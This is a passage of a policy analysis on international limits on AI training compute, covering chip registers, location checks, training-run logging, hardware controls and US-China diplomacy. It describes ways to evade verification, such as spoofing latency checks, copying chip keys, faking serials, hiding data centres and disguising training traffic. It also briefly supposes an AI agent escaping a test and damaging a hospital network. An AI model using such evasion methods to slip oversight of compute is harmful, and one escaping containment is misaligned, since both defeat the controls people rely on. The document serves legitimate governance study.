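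The frontier company could not carry out its planned 29-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which would reach the limit after 7 hours. It could keep its chips and serve customers with existing models. A company like OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research and development, would lose much of its reason for having so many chips under the ban.

Aguirre's rules would not affect the university group or the start-up, since even the start-up would need about 19 months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The frontier company would have to register its run but could complete it. A site the size of Meta's Prometheus could reach the 10<sup>27</sup> cap in about 38 days, so the cap would limit the very largest developers.

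### Adjusting the limits

Measuring clusters in H100-equivalents adjusts the limit for faster chips, but not for falling prices. By computing speed, the limit of 16 H100s allows only seven B200s, and would allow fewer of any faster successor. If the price of computing power fell by 30% a year, as Alexander estimates, a cluster at the limit would cost about $84,000 in 2030, compared with $500,000 in 2025. Many more small businesses would then exceed the limit, and regulators would have a reason to raise it.

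Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute limits over time. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three a year, or 81 in four years. To keep the same abilities out of reach after four years, regulators would have to lower the threshold for banned training runs from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to about 10<sup>22</sup>, and the cluster limit from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. A single gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 would exceed that cluster limit. At Epoch AI's best guess of a factor of 10 a year, the same 81-fold drop would take about two years.

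Scher and colleagues would slow progress in AI algorithms because they don't want governments to monitor home computers. An international office would identify research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would allow some of this research under supervision and ban anyone from pursuing, teaching or publishing the rest. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. The boundary would be hard to draw, because a better training method for a medical model may also work for a chatbot.

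The draft agreement also allows its compute limits to be changed. Its technical body would test models trained within the limits to learn what a given amount of compute can produce. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Giving both countries a veto would prevent either from loosening the rules alone. But the veto works poorly for a limit that weakens over time if left unchanged, because a government that wanted looser rules could get them by blocking each adjustment.

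Under Plan A, regulators would mostly raise the ceiling as they gained confidence in their safety methods. They would favour progress from bigger training runs over progress from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't take back an algorithm once it is known. The plan would also have companies publish nearly all their research, even though this would give a hidden project the best available methods. Plan A accepts this risk because open research lets outsiders check how companies train their models.

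Regulation would eventually need to cover consumer hardware too. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, so nobody could do it secretly today. If production of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would cap production with tradable permits or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI. Buyers might then pay more for a laptop, but they wouldn't need a licence to own one.

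## Could compliance be verified?

A government that limits its own AI companies will want evidence that its rivals are obeying the same limits. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, an ideal verification scheme would show one party that another is following the rules while protecting both parties' most important secrets. Under an agreement on AI chips, inspectors would have to account for all the chips and find out where they are and what they are doing. Methods for locating chips are the most developed, and Nvidia already offers one to its customers. Nobody has built a complete system for checking what a foreign data centre's chips are doing.

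### Are all the chips accounted for?

Production of new chips is easier to verify because so few companies make them. Inspectors could compare TSMC's wafer count with the records of memory makers and packaging companies, as in the earlier H200 example.

A factory could still cheat by understating how many of its chips work. A wafer has room for about 60 H100s, and some come out faulty. If 50 work and the factory reports 49, it can set aside 2% of its working chips without changing the wafer count. But the hidden processors would need memory, so a memory supplier would have to be willing to hide some of its output too. Inspectors could make cheating harder by watching the factory destroy its rejects.

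Chips already in use are harder to count because no common register of them exists. The big American technology companies know what they own, but many other chips passed through distributors and small resellers, and some went to smugglers.

If a register missed only 1% of today's world stock of about 44 million H100-equivalents, it would miss 440,000. In one cluster, those chips could finish the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP training run from the earlier example in less than a week. They would reach the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement in about an hour and a half. An error of 1% is optimistic, since Epoch AI's low and high estimates for chips smuggled into China alone differ by more than a million.

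Inspectors can test a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If 1% of the registered chips are missing, the chance that a sample of *s* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99<sup>*s*</sup>.

For 300 chips this is 95%, whether the register lists 100,000 chips or 40 million. But sampling can't find chips that never entered the register, which is why the factory records matter.

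Serial numbers can also be faked. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) cite the Supermicro indictment, which alleges that the defendants put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace equipment that had already gone to China, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. A working chip can also prove its identity with a cryptographic key stored inside it.

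Instead of sending inspectors, a government could ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to its nearest embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would be only a small burden, because data centres already replace broken chips. An American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia GPUs physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake chip.

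### Where are they?

The most widely favoured way to locate a chip is to time its reply to a message. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

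Timing how long a chip takes to answer a server gives only a maximum distance between them, because indirect routes and busy equipment add delay. A chip 100 km away might take 10 milliseconds to answer, so a slow answer is only a reason to investigate further. A fast answer is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, for example, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. Timing answers to several servers narrows down the location.

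Estimates of the accuracy of location checks vary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (97 km), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund gives about 50. Both groups support the checks. CSET's figure is about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Any of these would usually be enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to tell a declared data centre from an undeclared one in the same city.

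The method is cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that set out the idea, says it is less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. They estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chips' built-in software (firmware) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a large network of servers. Even the top of that range is about 5% of BIS's 2026 budget. Fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

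Engineers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100, and Nvidia introduced a location service called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs to use the service (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). It gave no start date. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs; 100,000 B200s would have about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. The service relies on signed reports from the chips. Nvidia reportedly supports these reports only on Blackwell and newer generations, so the many H100s and H200s in use may be left out.

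A chip can respond to a location check only if it is installed and connected to a network, so the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would not have responded. A well-resourced opponent could also manipulate the delays used to estimate a chip's location, take over a landmark server, or copy the chip's key so that a decoy responds in its place.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tests a way to identify chips without a stored key. Small manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a GPU finish when they race to update the same counter, and that order serves as a fingerprint. In a test on 24 H200s, the method matched 98.8% of single runs to the right chip. Taking the better match from two runs raised the figure to 100%.

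Their method is a long way from practical use. They don't yet know whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, warms up or moves. Each test also takes about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem if the same answer has to prove the chip's location. Cheating that made the test run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide an extra 2,900 km between chip and server.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026). They favour signal-delay checks run by a certified third party, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They consider delay checks more robust than video inspections or asking owners to mail in chips, although Avellar and Grunewald rate mailed-in chips as highly effective. CSET also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" which have received too little attention.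 One is that they don't show who is using a chip, so every GPU in a Malaysian data centre would pass even if a Chinese company rented them all.

### What are they doing?

An operator could declare what each group of chips is for, such as training a particular model or serving customers. Inspectors would then need a way to check these declarations without seeing the model or its training data.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that each chip's firmware briefly freeze the chip at random moments and store only a hash, a short code calculated from the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. Anyone who later sees the weights can check that they match the code, but nobody can work out the weights from the code alone.

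The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, collect the hashes of the model's weights and ask for the matching transcripts. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to check that it produces the recorded weights. Repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run, but a sample may be enough. If 5% of the stretches were falsely reported, a random sample of 60 would include at least one false stretch 95% of the time.

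The number of chips that inspectors must visit depends mainly on the size of the run they want to catch. In a simplified form of Shavit's formula, it is

*s* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *qr*),

where *p* is the desired chance of detection, *q* is the share of all chips that took part, and *r* is the chance that a participating chip recorded any weights.

Suppose the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a developer secretly uses twice that. Only the second half of the training is incriminating, since the developer could lawfully have stopped at the limit. Finishing that half in 30 days would take at least 38,600 H100s running at full speed, or 0.088% of a world stock of 44 million. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average, 95% of the participating chips will do so at least once in that time. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors must check about 2,800 chips every 30 days.

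The table repeats the calculation for other limits. It uses Shavit's assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Training limit (FLOP) | H100s needed to exceed it twofold | Chips inspected per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 386,000 | 3,300 | 3 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 38,600 | 34,000 | 34 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3,860 | 340,000 | 340 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 386 | 3.4 million | 3,400 |

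So if the technology worked, a handful of people could make the chip visits for Aguirre's proposed cap of 10<sup>27</sup>. The visits for MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> would take about 12 times as many inspectors as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Either limit would also require people to analyse the transcripts and keep the register.

Shavit proposed a design and listed its unsolved problems. Repeating a stretch of training rarely gives exactly the same weights, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. Inspectors would have to accept small differences without letting cheaters exploit them. Inspectors also have no simple way to tell from a chip whether it is training a model or simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. An owner with unlimited unsupervised access to a chip could eventually defeat its security,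 although a later inspection might find the damage.

Because of that last problem, inspectors may not want to depend on the chip alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chip, two use separate monitoring devices and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. If three independent layers each missed 30% of violations, together they would miss about 3%. The layers would be less independent if the same government controlled the building, the equipment and the staff.

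Some of the separate devices would monitor the network. A tap on a data centre's cables can record what goes in and out, and inspectors can re-run a sample of the work on machines they trust to see whether the declared program produces the recorded output. Traffic patterns also help identify training, since chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate users. Inspectors could even limit the speed of the links between groups of chips, which would obstruct training while still allowing many chatbots to run. But methods such as DiLoCo reduce the traffic that training needs, and in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look like ordinary inference.

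Other devices would measure electricity use. Chips draw much more power when busy, so a hall of chips that the operator had declared idle should use much less than one at work. A power meter outside the chip doesn't depend on the chip's software, but it can't distinguish a permitted calculation from a forbidden one.

A more ambitious option is to build enforcement into the hardware. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, argued that many chips already have much of the required functionality, such as the ability to run only approved firmware. These features would need much stronger protection against owners who wanted to break them.

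In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-evident enclosure with a second processor that checks its instructions and data. They developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency. The second processor could count operations, prove to an outsider that a run had stayed within a limit, or block work that broke the rules. Governments could agree to change the rules without replacing the hardware. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne also consider adding the equipment to existing chips and adapting the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reviewed the proposals and described them as still "conceptual".

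### Finding undeclared data centres

Monitoring declared chips does not detect a secret data centre full of undeclared ones. The 440,000 chips missed in the earlier example would need about 600 MW, including cooling. Using that much power in one place is hard to hide, because the site needs large transformers and power lines, and nearly all the electricity becomes heat that cooling equipment must remove. Satellites can photograph the equipment and detect warm roofs with infrared cameras.

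But an aluminium smelter can use as much electricity, so a government might put a data centre beside one and attribute the power use to the smelter. The owner could also spread the chips over 440 sites with 1,000 each, which satellites would be unlikely to detect. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) therefore adds customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers to remote sensing and energy monitoring. Somebody has to buy the network equipment and hire the engineers, and anyone involved might talk.

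In the 1980s the IAEA concentrated its nuclear inspections on declared facilities and missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. It later began to assess all the available information about a country, including its research and imports. Even so, Western intelligence services found Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before the inspectors knew about it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. Environmental sampling would be hard to adapt to AI. Inspectors can detect uranium particles at a site long after the work has stopped, but a training run leaves no such residue, and someone can copy the finished model elsewhere and erase the original.

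### The dispute over built-in controls

Nvidia rejects any function that would let someone switch off its chips remotely. In August 2025 the company said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could use them too. This objection is serious because, if one set of keys could stop every Nvidia GPU, a thief or hostile government that stole the keys could shut down hospitals and banks along with AI companies. Dividing the keys among several parties would reduce the risk but not remove it.

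The objection is much weaker against location checks. A chip can answer a signed message without accepting commands from the server, and the function doesn't have to be secret. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund made this point in defending the Chip Security Act. It also says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the text it quotes from the bill shows only that the bill doesn't require them.

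Nvidia's conduct also suggests that location checks are practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, but Nvidia made its own service mandatory for many customers less than three weeks later.

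China has a different objection, that the chips could contain backdoors. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and there is no public evidence of one in the H20. Supporters of location checks reply that measuring how long a chip takes to respond doesn't require a backdoor, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

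That reply doesn't fully answer the Chinese concern. An American company writes and signs the firmware, and a later update could turn a reporting function into a shut-off. BIS also uses records from Nvidia's service in its audits. Other foreign buyers may have similar doubts, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would erode global trust in American technology.

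An international agreement could address some of this by giving both sides the same access. American and Chinese engineers could examine the firmware together, run landmark servers in each other's countries and use monitoring devices that either side could take apart. The United States would need the same assurance about Huawei's chips. Joint inspection would make it harder to include a hidden function, but neither government could completely rule one out in a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

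### What could be checked now

If the governments concerned allowed it, inspectors could almost immediately start inspecting the 60 or so very large data centres that hold about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. They could count the chips, install power meters and compare purchases with suppliers' records. These checks would be enough to verify a promise not to build bigger sites, or a promise to switch off particular ones. Avellar and Grunewald think that random returns and delay-based location checks could be in use within about a year. Both methods would help most with newer chips in countries that cooperate.

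Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are fairly optimistic about verification despite making deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They outline workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement and argue that research now would reduce both the cost and the security concerns. They expect detailed rules for AI inside weapons and other mobile devices to be much harder to verify, because armed forces would be very unlikely to let a rival inspect such devices.

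It will take years to develop a way to verify a limit on training without exposing a company's secrets. Engineers first have to build Shavit's logging system or something like it, then let skilled attackers try to break it. Sealed guarantee processors would take longer, because designing a leading chip takes a year or more and the new chips must then replace the old ones. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5 times a year and every new chip had the hardware, 16% of chips would lack it after two years. If an agreement instead held the stock constant and owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, 60% would still lack it after two years.

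## Would the United States, China and the chip-making countries agree?

These countries probably won't agree soon. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but neither has publicly proposed to the other a limit on chips or training runs. The countries that supply them with machines, memory and data centres want to keep selling, and some are already resisting limits that the United States wants.

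### The United States

The United States would give up the most under a joint limit, because it has about seven times as much AI compute as China and the strongest models. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI strategy titled *Winning the Race*. The administration also objects to international control in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

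Trump still held much the same view when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that Trump planned to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and that he named the Justice Department as the main guardrail. Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law, so they are a poor substitute for a compute cap, which is meant to stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it.

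Congress is mostly pushing for tighter export controls rather than a treaty. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls as Xi arrived, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### China

China sounds keener on international rules, but the organisation it proposed in July 2025 would not have capped anyone's compute. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to share the technology and coordinate rules. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. At the White House in 2026, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

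Whether China would accept a cap probably depends on what is capped. A freeze on chip production would lock in the American lead. A limit on the size of training runs would hold back American companies more than Chinese ones, since American companies have the largest clusters. China would therefore probably prefer a limit on training runs, and the United States a freeze on chip production. MIRI's draft agreement allows for both.

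China's record on nuclear arms control is not encouraging. It has refused to join the United States and Russia in limiting warheads, arguing that they have far more, and it could make the same argument about chips. In July 2024 it also suspended arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

### The talks of 2026

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls.

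Six days later, after Xi's visit, both governments announced a channel for handling such incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" due to meet by November.

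An incident channel could be useful. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. But in mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

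Trump and Xi held their third meeting of that year in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how this would work. An officer who took a few seconds to approve a target proposed by Maven would arguably count as "involved".

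None of these steps limits chips, data centres or training runs, though stronger measures could follow. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the hotline didn't require either side to give up any weapons, so agreeing to it was weak evidence of what they would give up later.

The two governments have also kept talking through new disputes over chips. On 17 November, the day after the United States released its rule on renting chips abroad, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, suggests China might use its rare earths again. Xi still met Trump two days after the warning, and they agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January.

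### The Netherlands, Japan and the MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan have restricted sales of chipmaking machines to China since 2023, but less than Washington wants. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, but it does sell the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, there. *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese customers provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, or €9.52 billion, and that the company expects about 20% in 2026.

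The MATCH Act, which senators from both parties introduced in April 2026, is meant to close this gap. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their companies' equipment. This threat is credible because ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego. The servicing restrictions matter because the machines need spare parts and software updates to stay accurate. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the bill covers more types of DUV machine than the Dutch rules do.

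IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is more than four-fifths of its 2025 sales in China, so the figure seems to assume a very broad ban. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. He has an obvious interest in saying so, though critics of the chip controls make the same argument about Huawei.

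The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far" and that, if it passed, his government would ask the United States not to enforce it (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). His priority was to get the chip curbs removed from the annual defence bill, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

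This effort had not succeeded by 9 December. On the morning of the 8th, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. The text of the defence bill, published later that day, included the act. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy now. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against it.

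The Dutch also have to worry about Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 their government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China. European carmakers soon ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its takeover order within weeks.

Japan restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment, but its rules have gaps, such as for Tokyo Electron's etching machines. Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron could lose business under the MATCH Act.

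These companies would find a global limit on chip production harder to accept than the MATCH Act, because they would lose orders in Taiwan and the United States as well as China. Their governments might find it easier in some ways, because no foreign rival could take the lost orders and the rules would be negotiated.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea has two reasons to be cautious. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes working memory in Wuxi, and both plants need American permission to receive new equipment. Both companies also profit from the AI boom, and Bernstein estimates that together they earned about $16 billion from high-bandwidth memory in the third quarter of 2026. If a production limit halved their sales at the same prices, they would lose about $8 billion a quarter.

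Taiwan has followed Washington more closely. In June 2025 it put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own export control list. But an international agreement would worry Taiwan. Many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on TSMC helps protect them, because it gives other countries a reason to prevent a Chinese attack. Under MIRI's draft, China could also veto the sale of new machines to TSMC.

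Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, and Beijing would object to its signing a treaty as a state. Nuclear inspection offers a way around this. The IAEA stopped recognising Taiwan's government in the early 1970s but still inspects its reactors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. Inspectors could visit TSMC's factories on similar terms if Beijing and Taipei both accepted them.

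### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia wants data centres, whether American or Chinese companies pay for them. In 2023 and 2024 Amazon, Oracle, Microsoft and Google announced about $17 billion of investment there, and ByteDance about $2 billion. If Malaysia had to choose, the American money would matter more, and in 2025 it began to require permits for exports of American AI chips. But much of its data-centre industry rents computing power to Chinese companies.

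Singapore is mainly a trading centre. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. The government therefore has a strong interest in the country's reputation for honest trade. In November 2026 it confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026).

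An agreement that let Chinese companies rent chips in inspected data centres might suit both countries better than the American rules that now apply to them. Neither country has much influence over whether the United States and China negotiate one.

### What made earlier agreements work or fail

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The authority would inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its own bombs only once this system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also feared that inspectors would act as spies, and that it would lose every vote on punishment because the United States had more allies. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union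 tested a bomb in August 1949.

The order of steps could cause the same problem in an AI agreement. If China had to open its data centres before American companies stopped training new models, it would expose its secrets while falling further behind. Plan A is meant to avoid this by having both sides pause and count each other's chips at the same time. The MIRI draft gives both countries a veto, which answers the Soviet objection but also lets either country block action against itself.

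The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has about 190 members. Most agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The IAEA checks that they comply. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, but American and Soviet protection of allies also reduced the demand for bombs.

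The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so it is a better model for an agreement between the AI powers and everyone else than for one between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, and each side could count the other's launch sites from satellites. The United States and China are not close to parity in chips.

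From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Members had a common enemy, and each could veto another's request to sell a restricted item, but companies in member countries still evaded the controls. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company misdescribed machines for making quieter submarine propellers to get a licence, then sold them to the Soviet Union.

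The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, has 42 members, and each decides for itself what to license. Changes to the common control lists need every member's consent, so any member, including Russia, can block them. China and Taiwan are not members. The arrangement is therefore of little use against China, and the United States has negotiated chip controls with a few allies instead. The MATCH Act would go further and try to recreate CoCom's discipline by threatening allies, without giving them a veto over US exports.

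### Chips and uranium

Enriched uranium and AI chips are both hard to make, and both have many lawful uses. Inspectors can count either one and focus on a few plants. The two are otherwise quite different.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest amount of concern | 25 kg of uranium-235, by the IAEA's standard | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Needed for each further weapon or model | The same amount again | A few chips to run a copy |
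| Useful life | Practically unlimited | About five years |
| Traces left after use | Particles that inspectors can find | None |
| Civilian market | About $14 billion a year for natural uranium at $80 a pound | $107.6 billion in one quarter for Nvidia's data-centre business |

The short life of chips makes them easier to control than uranium. If a state hid 100,000 chips and couldn't get new ones, its cluster would be outdated and partly broken after a few years, while hidden uranium would still be usable.

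Chips are much harder to control than uranium because the market is so much larger. Nvidia's data centre business takes in more in two weeks than the world's natural uranium is worth in a year, and far more companies would lobby against a limit. Governments negotiating over uranium had also seen what one bomb did to Hiroshima, while no comparable event has convinced governments that AI is as dangerous as its critics fear.

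### Do export controls make an agreement more likely?

Supporters say the controls give the United States leverage because it could offer China chips in exchange for limits on AI training. But Beijing has been turning away H200s that it could have, so offering finished chips may not get Washington much in return. Chipmaking machines would be a better offer because they would help China become independent, but for the same reason Washington would probably be least willing to sell them.

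The controls may also give governments more time to reach an agreement, although Chinese models are only 3 to 10 months behind on most tests. The extra time helps only if governments use it to negotiate, and in September they kept chip controls out of the talks. A large lead may also make the United States less willing to sign, since it would have little reason to stop a race it expected to win.

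The argument about monitoring is stronger. To enforce the controls, American officials and companies are building buyer records and ways to locate chips, and treaty inspectors would need both. China could not trust these systems unless it could examine and share them. It now cites them as a reason to distrust American chips.

The Cold War suggests that hostile export controls and arms agreements can coexist, although critics say the controls destroy trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 missile limits and a 1987 ban on medium-range missiles while CoCom was denying the Soviet Union computers and machine tools. But those treaties covered weapons that each side made for itself, whereas an AI agreement would cover the same chips as the export controls. A Chinese official would reasonably ask whether giving inspectors a list of China's data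 centres would help BIS decide what to add to the Entity List. An agreement could forbid that use of the list, but China would have to trust the United States to comply.

Critics also warn that the controls are pushing China to build its own supply chain. An agreement that China had signed could still cover its factories, but inspectors would have no foreign suppliers' records to compare with Chinese ones, and China could leave the agreement more easily. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and made bombs with plutonium from its own reactor. China's factories are too far behind for this objection to be decisive now, but it will become more serious if they catch up.

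The controls could help bring about an agreement if the United States were willing to trade them for one. Congress is about to make that harder, because the defence bill's ban on Blackwell sales would keep Trump from offering those chips in a negotiation for at least 18 months. Such laws can also outlast their purpose. In 1974 Congress made normal trade with the Soviet Union depend on whether its citizens were free to emigrate, and it kept the restriction on Russia until 2012, about two decades after Russians became free to leave.
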